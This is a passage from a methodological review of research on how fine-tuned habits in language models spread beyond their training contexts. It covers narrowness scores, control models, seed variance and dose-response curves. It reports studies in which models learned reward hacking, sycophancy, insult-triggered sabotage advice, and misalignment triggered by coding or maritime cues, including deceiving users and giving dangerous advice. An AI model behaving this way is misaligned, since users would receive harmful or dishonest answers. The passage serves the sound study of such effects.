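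Two of the behaviours, mentioning goblins and solving maths problems with brief reasoning, are harmless. The other two, sycophancy and reward hacking, are faults. Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, and reward hacking means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The goblin data consisted of replies that mentioned a goblin in response to ordinary requests, such as a question about the time in Perth. The researchers kept 1,000 requests out of training for the test.

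They summarise each model's results in a narrowness score. Let B(s, t) be the expression rate of a model trained under system prompt s and tested under system prompt t. With k other test prompts,

narrowness(s) = B(s, s) − (1/k) × Σ B(s, t),

where the sum runs over the k test prompts other than s. The researchers leave out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A score near 0 means that the behaviour is about as frequent under the other prompts as under the training prompt. The highest possible score is 100 points, for a behaviour that always appears under the training prompt and never elsewhere.

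The table shows results for the "helpful assistant" prompt on Qwen3-4B, and averages over three other training prompts.

| Behaviour | Trained under | Rate under the training prompt | Average rate under others | Narrowness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | "Helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Goblins | Three other prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.4 |
| Reward hacking | "Helpful assistant" | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
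| Reward hacking | Three other prompts | 78.0% | 27.0% | 51.0 |
| Sycophancy | Three other prompts | 67.1% | 46.1% | 21.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result for the "helpful assistant" prompt, mentioning goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences between training prompts to how closely each one resembles the model's default persona internally. The spread also depends on the behaviour, since much of the reward hacking and most of the sycophancy spread beyond the three prompts that confined goblins almost completely.

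An arbitrary label in the system prompt does little to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice under a prompt that stated a random "deployment code". On general questions, the model gave misaligned answers 60.7% of the time with the code and 49.3% of the time under other prompts. When the training prompt instead told the model that it was a homunculus, the rates were 67.0% with that prompt and 27.7% under others. The persona confined the habit better, but far from completely.

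All these contexts are fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues point out that a context can also build up over several turns of conversation, or come from a document or the way a user frames a request. A preference that doesn't spread to other system prompts might still spread to one of these other kinds of context, which the grid doesn't test.

### Where the narrowness score misleads

A single score leaves out a lot of the grid. In these invented cases, very different models get the same result.

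| Invented case | Rate under the training prompt | Rates under four other prompts | Narrowness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learning | 10% | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5 |
| Strong, broad habit | 90% | 85%, 85%, 85%, 85% | 5 |
| Even leakage | 80% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 60 |
| Concentrated leakage | 80% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 80% | 60 |

Zhao and colleagues state that a low score indicates broad spread only if the behaviour is strong under both the training prompt and the others. By that rule, their score of −0.5 for reward hacking is a clear case of broad spread. The model in the first row barely learned the behaviour, so its score of 5 doesn't qualify. Dividing the outside rate by the inside rate would distinguish the two models that score 5 (their ratios are 0.5 and 0.94), but a ratio is unreliable when the inside rate is as low as in the first row.

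The average also doesn't show which other prompts produce the behaviour. In the last row, the habit is as strong under one other prompt as it is under the training prompt. If a company used that prompt for all its customers, goblins would appear in 80% of replies, even though the model has a high narrowness score. Publishing the highest outside rate next to the average would reveal this, and publishing the full grid would be better still.

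The score also doesn't account for how often the model showed the behavior before training. This hardly matters for goblins, which untrained models rarely mention, but it could matter for sycophancy. If the untrained model already confirmed 40% of wrong answers under every prompt (an invented figure), training would have added 27 percentage points inside the training context and only 6 outside. Most of the 46.1% rate outside would then have been present before training and would not be evidence of spread. Subtracting the untrained model's rate for each prompt would correct the score.

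The choice of test prompts also affects the result. One prompt in the goblin test forbids any mention of goblins, and adding more like it would make the same model's preference seem to spread less. Such prompts are still useful. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it still accepted 26.2% of them under a system prompt that told it to refuse, while the untrained model accepted none. A habit that persists against a direct instruction is a more serious finding than one that appears when nothing discourages it, and averaging the two hides the difference.

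Scores for different behaviours may not be comparable either. For brief reasoning, the score is the percentage by which answers are shorter under the training prompt than under the others. If answers average 150 tokens under the training prompt and 300 under the others, the score is 50. On the same relative scale, the goblin behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" would score about 30 instead of 16.6. This difference in scales would distort a ranking of behaviours by narrowness, but it doesn't undermine the researchers' correlations, which they calculate within each behaviour.

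### Goblins in a deployed system

The goblin experiment imitates the habit that OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward encouraged. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI also compared outputs for the same task with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher.

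Nerdy's shares of goblin mentions (66.7%) and of responses (2.5%) imply that the number of mentions per response under that prompt was about

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI takes the nearly equal proportional growth with and without the prompt as evidence of spread.

A habit can be concentrated under one prompt and still have spread. Suppose mentions of goblins rose from 0.78% to 7.8% of responses under the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere (invented rates with the same ratio of 78). Both rates rose tenfold, so in relative terms the habit spread completely. But the narrowness score is 7.7 points out of a possible 7.8, and the transfer ratio is only about 0.01. A company might care more about the absolute rate than either measure, since 0.1% means that a thousand in every million responses mention goblins.

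OpenAI applied the creature-friendly reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so spread is a plausible explanation for the rise in creature metaphors under other prompts. The company didn't report a matched model trained without that reward, so something else in the training could have encouraged these metaphors under every prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training examples for later models, which then learn the habit directly.

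The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. That drop doesn't show whether the habit had spread to other prompts, because Nerdy was the source of two-thirds of the mentions, and removing it would lower the total even if the model behaved the same under every other prompt. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. So the habit appeared without its original prompt, although goblins in GPT-5.5's own training data may explain that.

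The controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues gave a different result. One of its 15 training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit trained under that line stayed confined to it, with a narrowness score of 61.9. OpenAI trained much larger models by reinforcement learning and reused some of their outputs, while the researchers trained small models on a fixed set of examples. Any of these differences could explain why the habit spread in one case and not the other. OpenAI's account shows that a habit rewarded under one prompt can turn up across a product used by millions of people, but not how much of that spread came from generalisation.

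A habit can also be obvious in a product's traffic and absent from a small test. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get GPT models to mention goblins in basic single-turn chats, both without a system prompt and with the one from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI had by then added an instruction against goblins to Codex, which may explain the failures with the Codex prompt. Without a system prompt, the test may simply have been too small. If one response in a thousand mentions a goblin, a hundred chats have a 90% chance of containing none, unless the tester happens to choose prompts that resemble those that produced the habit.

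## Comparison models: untrained, neutrally trained and oppositely trained

An experiment on a planted preference, like OpenAI's account of the goblins, is hard to interpret without a comparison model. For example, fine-tuning a model on stories about spreadsheets also gives it practice at writing stories, which could change its choices even if no preference has spread.

Researchers separate these effects with up to three comparison models: the untrained model, a neutral-trained model and a model trained to hold the opposite preference. If each name below stands for how often that model makes a particular choice, the subtractions are

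planted − untrained = total change  
neutral − untrained = effect of fine-tuning as such  
planted − neutral = effect of the preference  
planted − opposite = effect of reversing the preference.

The total change from the untrained model is the effect of fine-tuning itself plus the effect of the preference. In the spreadsheet experiment, training on the "likes" stories raised Kimi-K2.6's rate of choosing spreadsheets from 36% to 66%. Of those 30 points, 7 came from training on stories at all and 23 from the liking. The two oppositely trained models differ by 50 points, 23 from the liking and 27 from the dislike.

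The choice of baseline also changes the transfer ratio for the held-out logic puzzles.

| Compared with | "Likes spreadsheets" | "Dislikes spreadsheets" |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | (61 − 38) / (66 − 36) ≈ 0.8 | (32 − 38) / (16 − 36) = 0.3 |
| Neutral-trained model | (61 − 36) / (66 − 43) ≈ 1.1 | (32 − 36) / (16 − 43) ≈ 0.15 |
| Each other | (61 − 32) / (66 − 16) ≈ 0.6 | the same |

The neutral stories made Kimi choose spreadsheets 7 points more often and logic puzzles 2 points less often. When the untrained model is the baseline, those changes count as part of the preference. They make the liking look larger on the trained tasks and smaller on the held-out ones, so its ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.8. They do the reverse for the dislike, so its ratio doubles. Comparing the opposite models with each other cancels the effect of fine-tuning, but the single ratio of 0.6 doesn't show that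 the liking spread much further than the dislike.

The baseline matters even more for GPT-4.1. *Story Imprinting* reports that GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before training and 19% after training on the "dislikes" stories. The neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets substantially less often. If they lowered the rate by more than 5 points, the "dislikes" model chose spreadsheets more often than the neutral one, and its apparent mild dislike came from training on stories in general.

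### What a matched control has to match

A neutral-trained model removes only the effects that its training data share with the planted data. The closer the match, the fewer explanations remain.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, needed a very closely matched comparison model because their training data contained only numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano in its system prompt that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on its output. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

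This before-and-after difference could have a mundane cause, such as training on lists of numbers making a model's one-word answers less varied. So the researchers also trained a copy on numbers that the same model had written in the same format, but without the prompt to love owls. This control showed no comparable rise in its preference for owls. The preference also generally failed to transfer when the student was built on a different model from the teacher's, which makes it unlikely that the numbers contained a readable reference to owls.

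The controls in the original study of emergent misalignment included models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. One of the study's authors recalled in an online discussion that neither group became misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because it rules out the code itself as the cause. The misalignment came from training models to give insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

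Domingues and colleagues built a control for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets by keeping the prompts and replacing the bad answers with good ones. Misalignment hardly rose in the control models, so subtracting either the untrained or the neutrally trained baseline would give almost the same result. Choices between two acceptable options seem much easier to shift, as the next experiment shows.

### Elite universities and a choice of charities

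*Story Imprinting* also tests whether a model takes on the moral views of some characters more than others. One character in each story argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, show where that character studied.

The researchers made three datasets from the same 6,000 stories by changing only the names of the universities. In Elite→Future, characters from elite universities argue for future generations and those from other universities argue for people alive today. Elite→Present swaps the universities. For the third set, the fine-tuning baseline, the researchers assigned universities at random, so a character's university doesn't predict their views. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 four times on each set.

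They then had each model advise a donor who was choosing between two fictional charities. There were 24 pairs of charities, each shown in both orders. One pair was a foundation that watches for new pathogens and an initiative that hands out malaria nets. The models also answered 16 open questions about moral priorities, 100 times each, and a judge model sorted the answers by the view they expressed.

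| Share favouring the future | Untrained | Fine-tuning baseline | Elite→Future | Elite→Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16.3% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 25.2% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6, charities | 13.1% | 63.4% | 81.8% | 68.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, open questions | 23.3% | 61.3% | 84.2% | 61.8% |

For GPT-4.1's choice of charities, the Elite→Present model gives opposite results with different baselines:

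compared with the untrained model: 44.8 − 16.3 = +28.5 points  
compared with the fine-tuning baseline: 44.8 − 69.2 = −24.4 points.

The Elite→Future model moved 55.5 points towards the future relative to the untrained model, but the baseline model, whose training did not link universities to views, moved 52.9 points. Only the remaining 2.6 points can be attributed to the link. Someone who had only the untrained model for comparison would wrongly attribute the whole shift to it. They would also wrongly conclude that training GPT-4.1 on Yale graduates' arguments for people alive today makes it care more about the distant future.

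It isn't clear why the baseline moved so far. Untrained GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the charities with immediate, measurable results. The baseline was trained on thousands of stories, half in favour of the future and half in favour of the present, and that balance might well weaken the original preference. Training on any stories at all might also have caused the shift, since the neutral spreadsheet stories changed choices too. Training another model on stories about gardening would help to separate these two explanations.

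On the open questions, the baseline model stayed within 2.3 points of untrained GPT-4.1, but training may still have changed its views. The untrained model often gave mixed answers, while the fine-tuned models nearly always took a side. If 40% of the untrained model's answers were mixed (an invented figure), it would have favoured the future in 42% of the answers that took a side (25.2 of every 60), compared with slightly more than 27.5% for the baseline model. In that case, baseline training would have moved GPT-4.1's stated views towards the present, even though it moved the model's donations towards the future.

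Comparing the two opposite models avoids most of this problem, because they were trained on the same stories and both learned to take sides. For GPT-4.1, Elite→Future exceeds Elite→Present by 27.0 points on the charities and 33.7 on the open questions. For Kimi, the gaps are 13.3 and 22.4. All four gaps have the expected sign, which is good evidence that the characters' universities affected what the models learned.

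It is much harder to say which of the two pairings had the effect. In GPT-4.1, nearly all the gap on the charities comes from Elite→Present falling below the baseline, and most of the gap on the open questions comes from Elite→Future rising above it. In Kimi, Elite→Present ended 5.1 points above the baseline on the charities. A set with random universities should produce a model between the other two, so the Kimi result is odd, though it could be chance with four training runs per set.

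### Two sports models that drifted alike

Terry trained Southern and coastal sports models from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They are also an opposite pair, but the study had no neutrally trained model. Terry preregistered nine political questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each digit from 0 to 9.

Before fine-tuning, the model put over 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers much more widely. The original model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both fine-tuned models often rated theirs at 0. Both also increased their support for the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and supported abortion, usually a liberal one.

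With two opposite models, it is possible to split the change into a shared part and a directional part:

shared drift = (Southern + coastal) / 2 − untrained  
directional effect = (Southern − coastal) / 2.

Suppose the average rating on a question was 5.0 before training, 2.0 for the Southern model and 2.4 for the coastal one (invented figures). The shared drift is −2.8 and the directional effect is −0.2. A researcher who had trained only the Southern model would see a fall of 3 points and might attribute it to Southern politics. But the coastal model's rating also fell, by 2.6 points, so almost all of the Southern model's fall has nothing to do with region. Terry's results mostly follow this pattern.

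The shared drift could come from a new habit of voicing opinions or a loss of coherence, as Terry suggested, and sport itself might also have contributed. The models' confused explanations of their ratings are evidence for a loss of coherence. For example, a coastal model explained its top rating for abortion by talking about anxiety and taco ingredients. But some replies defended the rating sensibly, so incoherence may not be the only cause.

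Separating the explanations requires controls that remove the opinions or the sport. A control model trained on teams from all over the country would differ from the other two only in region, so it would probably drift as they did, whatever the cause.

| Control trained on | If voicing opinions causes the drift | If lost coherence causes it | If sport causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers ("Capital of France?" "Paris") | No drift | Drift | No drift |
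| Favourite colours or soups | Drift | Drift | No drift |
| Teams from the whole country | Drift | Drift | Drift |

Short factual questions are the most useful missing control, because only the lost-coherence explanation predicts that their answers would drift. Questions about favourite colours would then help show whether the training shifted the model's opinions in general or only those about sport.

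These rows leave out another possibility. The training data give almost a hundred different answers to one question, so a model can only lower its loss by spreading its probability over many answers. Training may have made it do the same on the political scale, where this would look like weaker political views. A model trained to name the same team every time would test this.

If the oppositely trained models differ little on politics, the sports preference may not have spread, or the models may hardly have learned it. Terry's tests covered only political questions and didn't measure how strongly each model favoured its region's teams, so the small difference is weaker evidence that the preference stayed narrow than it seems.

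### Unpopular tastes and popular ones

Woodruff controlled for the effect of voicing opinions. The idea for the experiment came from asking misaligned models about art, music and atmosphere. These models were more willing than ordinary models to state a preference and tended to prefer things most people dislike. Woodruff then tried the reverse by training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes alone, which led to the 15.9% of misaligned answers.

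Training the model to state preferences of any kind could have produced that figure. The control dataset therefore contained popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and just as strongly, and it caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff made four more datasets with longer answers, varying how strongly the model expressed its taste and whether the taste was popular. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Terry used.

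Data of this kind are easy to match closely. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a single template, with slots for the preference, the scenario and the intensity, that produces both popular and unpopular examples. It also tests the trained-in preference directly, with eight choices between a popular option and an unpopular one. The same check would have shown whether Terry's models had learned to prefer their teams.

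Popular tastes are not a fully neutral baseline. An assistant would probably name popular music anyway if pressed, so training on the control data requires a smaller change in its behaviour. The unpopular data may do more damage simply because they move the model further from its original behaviour.

The word "unpopular" can also mean several things. One reader of Woodruff's post asked how to distinguish a model that says evil things from one that says unpopular things, since many harmful views are both. The reader suggested testing unpopular but well-meant advice, such as telling people not to follow their passion when choosing a career. Another reader suggested placing the unpopular taste where it would be normal, such as on a doom metal forum, where praising Taylor Swift would be provocative. If misalignment depended on whether the taste was provocative and not on the genre, the model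 would have learned something about defying its audience. These would be better controls than popular tastes because they would change what the preference implies about whoever holds it while keeping most of the content the same.

### Trivial but unpleasant data

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) followed up on Woodruff's result by testing whether crude data would have the same effect. Claude wrote 200 correct and harmless answers with a scatological theme. For example, the assistant suggests manure when asked how a farmer might improve crops. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the data. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 nano occasionally gave harmful responses to the standard questions about misalignment, such as saying it wanted to hack into government systems or telling the user to mix household cleaning products.

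The first version of the experiment compared the scatological model only with the untrained one. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on such questions. He suggested adding a control model trained on similar questions with ordinary answers. Bostock added one, and it gave harmful answers less often than the scatological model.

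Bostock then noticed a flaw in the control. Training lowered the loss from about 6 nats per token to about 1 on the scatological answers, but only from about 3 to about 1 on the control answers. Nats use the natural logarithm, so a loss of 6 means that the model gave each correct token a typical probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. A loss of 3 corresponds to 5%, and a loss of 1 to 37%. Before training, the model was therefore much less likely to produce the scatological answers than the control answers. The same objection may apply to Woodruff's popular tastes.

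A fair control would have to be as surprising as the planted data. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* comes close. It rewrites the scatological answers in the language of mystical non-dualism, so that the farmer spreading manure becomes "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". Training started at a loss of about 7 nats, higher than Bostock's, but the model didn't reach the same level of misalignment, so surprise alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. However, this is one small dataset, and mystical answers may suggest a gentle speaker, which could offset some of the harm.

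Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Among coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on scatological answers. They call these rates a baseline for the effect of harmless but unusual data, and propose measuring the effect of harmful data against it. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.01% from an earlier study that trained models on misaligned code.

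The same dataset is therefore the treatment in Woodruff's study and the baseline in theirs. Both uses make sense. Comparing unpopular tastes with popular ones shows the effect of unpopularity, while comparing bad code with unpopular tastes shows what malice adds to oddity. By these figures malice adds nothing, but a gap of less than two points between separate studies means very little, because scoring choices alone can shift a rate by more than that. Gupta and colleagues rescored their own answers from the taste experiment and found a rate of 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. With GPT-4o mini, counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 3.72% to 9.62%. A baseline from another study is safe only if someone rescores both sets of answers in the same way.

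### Why one training run isn't enough

Even a perfectly matched pair of models will differ by chance. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) names two of these choices, the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters. It measures variation across three seeds and notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

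Asking a model more questions doesn't reduce this variation. If a researcher trains k models with different seeds and collects m answers from each, the variance of the average result is

σ²(runs) / k + σ²(answers) / (k × m).

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each model answers 800 yes-or-no questions, saying yes about half the time. With one planted model and one neutral model, the standard error of their difference is 8.8 points. Unlimited questions would lower it only to 8.5. Training four models of each kind would lower it to 4.4 with the same 800 questions.

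Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, using the same seed for the harmful version and its control. They argue that training randomness can't cause a difference between the two. A shared seed gives both models the same starting point, but their training then diverges because the answers differ, and another seed might have produced a larger or smaller gap. Elsewhere they acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates leave out variation between runs. On their scale of overall susceptibility, Gemma 3 12B has a 95% interval of 0.213 to 0.225, which reflects only the choice of test items. Qwen3-8B scores 0.236 and counts as clearly more susceptible. Each score averages 13 training runs on different datasets, which will cancel out some of the variation between runs, but the result for any single dataset depends on one run of each version.

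Most of *Story Imprinting* uses four seeds per dataset, which is a clear improvement, but the error bars may be too narrow. They were calculated by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the observed results to see how much the average varies. If the draws are from the four runs, the interval is about half as wide as it should be. With s as the standard deviation of the four results, a 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends about 3.18 × s/√4 ≈ 1.6s on either side of the average, while the bootstrap interval extends about 1.96 × √(3/4) × s/√4 ≈ 0.85s. The 50-point gap between the opposite spreadsheet models would still be clear if the error bars were doubled, but the 4-point fall in logic puzzles after the "dislikes" stories might not be.

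Terry trained only one model in each direction. Both models drifted in much the same way, so they serve as a kind of unplanned replication of the shared drift. The finding that the coastal model was less coherent than the Southern one has no such support, and another pair of seeds might reverse it.

A result can also depend on the training settings, which repeating a run with new seeds won't reveal. In a related experiment in *Story Imprinting*, when someone is confused, helpers from elite universities start making comparisons with one animal, such as otters, and helpers from other universities with another, such as octopuses. The researchers also trained with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn. After one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, Kimi-K2.6 used the elite helpers' animal in 44.7% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 13.0%. At five times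 that learning rate and twice the batch size, the preference for elite characters nearly disappeared, with figures of 26.5% and 23.3%.

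## Varying the amount of training data and bringing back its cues

A trained-in preference can look narrow because the model has barely learned it, or because nothing in the test resembles the training data. Researchers check the first possibility by varying the amount of training data that shows the behaviour. They check the second by adding cues from the training data to the test prompts, such as a request to format the answer as code when the training data were about code. In nearly all of these experiments, the trained-in behaviour is harmful.

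Dose can mean the number of examples that show the behaviour, their share of the dataset, or how many times the model is trained on each one. One dataset that Dubiński and colleagues used has 90 answers matching Hitler's biography among about 3,000 ordinary examples. These answers make up only 3% of the dataset, but training runs through it seven times, which gives 630 exposures to them. A single pass through 6,000 stories, 100 of which show a behaviour, gives 100 exposures. If the dataset's size is fixed, adding examples of the behaviour also removes ordinary ones, and either change could affect the model.

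A dose-response curve plots the expression rate against the dose. Measuring spread requires two curves, one for prompts inside the training context and one for prompts outside it, as in this invented example.

| Examples showing the behaviour (invented) | Rate inside | Rate outside | Gap | Outside ÷ inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 7% | 53 | 0.12 |
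| 4,000 | 85% | 25% | 60 | 0.29 |

As the dose rises, the widening gap between the curves suggests that the behaviour is becoming narrower, while the tenfold rise in the ratio suggests that it is becoming broader. All three rows lie close to a single straight line of the kind that Mukherjee and colleagues found on the probit scale, so the underlying tendency to spread is the same at every dose. Changing which part of the network is trained can alter the line. In three of their models, training only the early layers gave a steeper line than training the whole network.

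A gap between the strength of a preference inside and outside its training contexts is weak evidence that the preference is narrow if it is measured at only one amount of training data. The evidence is much better if the preference's strength outside those contexts stays flat at amounts of data where its strength inside them has levelled off.

### A hundred stories out of 6,000

*Story Imprinting* varied the number of training stories that showed a harmful habit. In these "sabotage" stories, a helper gives good advice until the other character insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the other stories, both characters stay polite and the advice stays good. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories that included 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories, with four training runs for each.

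In the tests, another model played a user asking for help with something that wasn't in the stories, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a tripping circuit breaker. The user either stayed polite or insulted the assistant once. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as harmful advice.

With 100 sabotage stories in its training data, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without any sabotage stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The table shows how the rates with rude users grew with the number of sabotage stories. For GPT-4.1, the table counts only severe cases, which are those with a score of 8 or more.

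| Sabotage stories out of 6,000 | GPT-4.1, severe cases only | Kimi-K2.6, all harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| 2,000 | 27.5% | 59.9% |

Training on twenty times as many stories only tripled the rate in both models. If the researchers had tested only the largest number of stories, they could easily have assumed that 100 would have almost no effect.

Some of this harmful advice might come from the model giving in to an unhappy user, so the researchers ran a second test with fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. For example, a user mentions having photosensitive epilepsy, later insults the assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to choose steady lights or a strobe for a party. In this test, the GPT-4.1 models trained on 100 sabotage stories made almost no unsafe recommendations. With 2,000 stories, the rate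 ranged from 8.4% to 64.4% across four scenarios. The amount of training data at which a habit seems to appear therefore depends on the test as well as on the training.

In the second test, the habit also sometimes appeared without an insult. After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, Kimi-K2.6 recommended the unsafe option to polite users in 2.8% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the scenario. In many of these replies, it first recommended the safe option and then allowed a little of the unsafe one. GPT-4.1 never recommended the unsafe option in 720 conversations with polite users, but its true rate could still be about 0.4%.

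### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

The sabotage stories have a deliberate trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can also learn an unintended one. They mixed the insecure code from the first study of emergent misalignment with helpful answers to everyday requests, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix. They then asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 100 answers to each from at least three training runs per mix.

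The model received every question both without a system prompt, which was the standard test, and with one that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This system prompt resembles the coding tasks in the training data but contains no harmful request.

| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, every mix up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
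| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers on the standard test stays almost flat as the share of insecure code in the training data grows. With the coding prompt, the rate rises, and most of the increase comes by the time insecure code makes up a fifth of the data. Even a 5% share led to some misaligned answers with the coding prompt. The prompt alone doesn't explain them, because the untrained model gave none. A developer who ran only the standard test would have found almost nothing wrong with a model trained on 90% insecure code.

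With the coding prompt, the models gave dangerous advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics that had nothing to do with code. Calling this habit simply "narrow" would be misleading, because it affects many kinds of behaviour even though it appears in few contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call it conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss either by changing the model's behaviour in general or by changing it only when certain features, such as code, are present. Adding ordinary chat examples favours the second kind of change, because a general change would make the chat answers less likely and so raise the loss on them, while a change tied to code would not.

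More than one prompt can produce the effect. Embedding the questions in a template for a web application also increased misalignment, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer increased it by a smaller amount. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

An earlier experiment shows how much a threshold can depend on the test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. On open questions without special cues, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health data was incorrect, but only once 75% of the code data was. The threshold for code is far above the 5% at which a problem appeared with the coding prompt. The two studies used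 different ordinary examples and different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 75% is clearly not a safe limit for insecure code.

Bringing back training cues can also reveal misalignment in control models that seemed well behaved. In the first study of emergent misalignment, models trained as a control on insecure code that users had requested for teaching appeared well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data seven times and put the test questions in a classroom setting, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. These models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the teaching data was a much better control for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

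### Poisonous fish and matched questions

The insecure-code mixes combine two very different kinds of data, which may make it easy for a model to keep them apart. Dubiński and colleagues also tried a mix of only recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood included something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data.

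The test used two versions of each of the eight questions, one ordinary and one with a maritime theme. The results are for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes.

| Ordinary question | Misaligned | Maritime version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
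| Feeling bored | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the untrained one on TruthfulQA, so a general check of honesty would have missed the problem.

The questions in each pair differ by only a few words, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between cooking and political questions. But the added words can change what kind of answer a question invites. Someone looking for quick money at sea may get suggestions about smuggling or illegal fishing from any model that is slightly prone to unsafe answers. Testing a model trained only on safe recipes, including fish recipes, would show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

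Training on more poisonous recipes led to more misaligned answers, eventually including answers to ordinary questions. The study's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any proportion of poisonous recipes, but its detailed results show some for GPT-4.1 even at 10%, and more at 30%. With the same recipes, one could therefore conclude that misalignment appears only with fish in one model but is partly general in another.

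### Good data after bad

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which gave it a misalignment score of 17.7%. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well. The test used open-ended questions on many subjects, so it couldn't show whether the misalignment would return when a prompt contained a cue from the original training data.

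Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate in the standard test.

A rate of 0.41% is very low. With eight questions, 100 answers each and three training runs, it is about ten answers out of 2,400, too few for the exact rate to mean much. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the ordinary conversations came from a different dataset, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Even so, later training had removed most of the problem. The remaining risk depends on how often users supply the cue, which for a coding assistant could be in nearly every conversation.

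### An average over eight questions

An average can hide opposite trends. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but for some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, including one where the user offers to grant the model a single wish. The invented numbers below show how this can happen with an average close to the real one.

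| Misaligned answers (invented) | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| The wish question | 60% | 20% |
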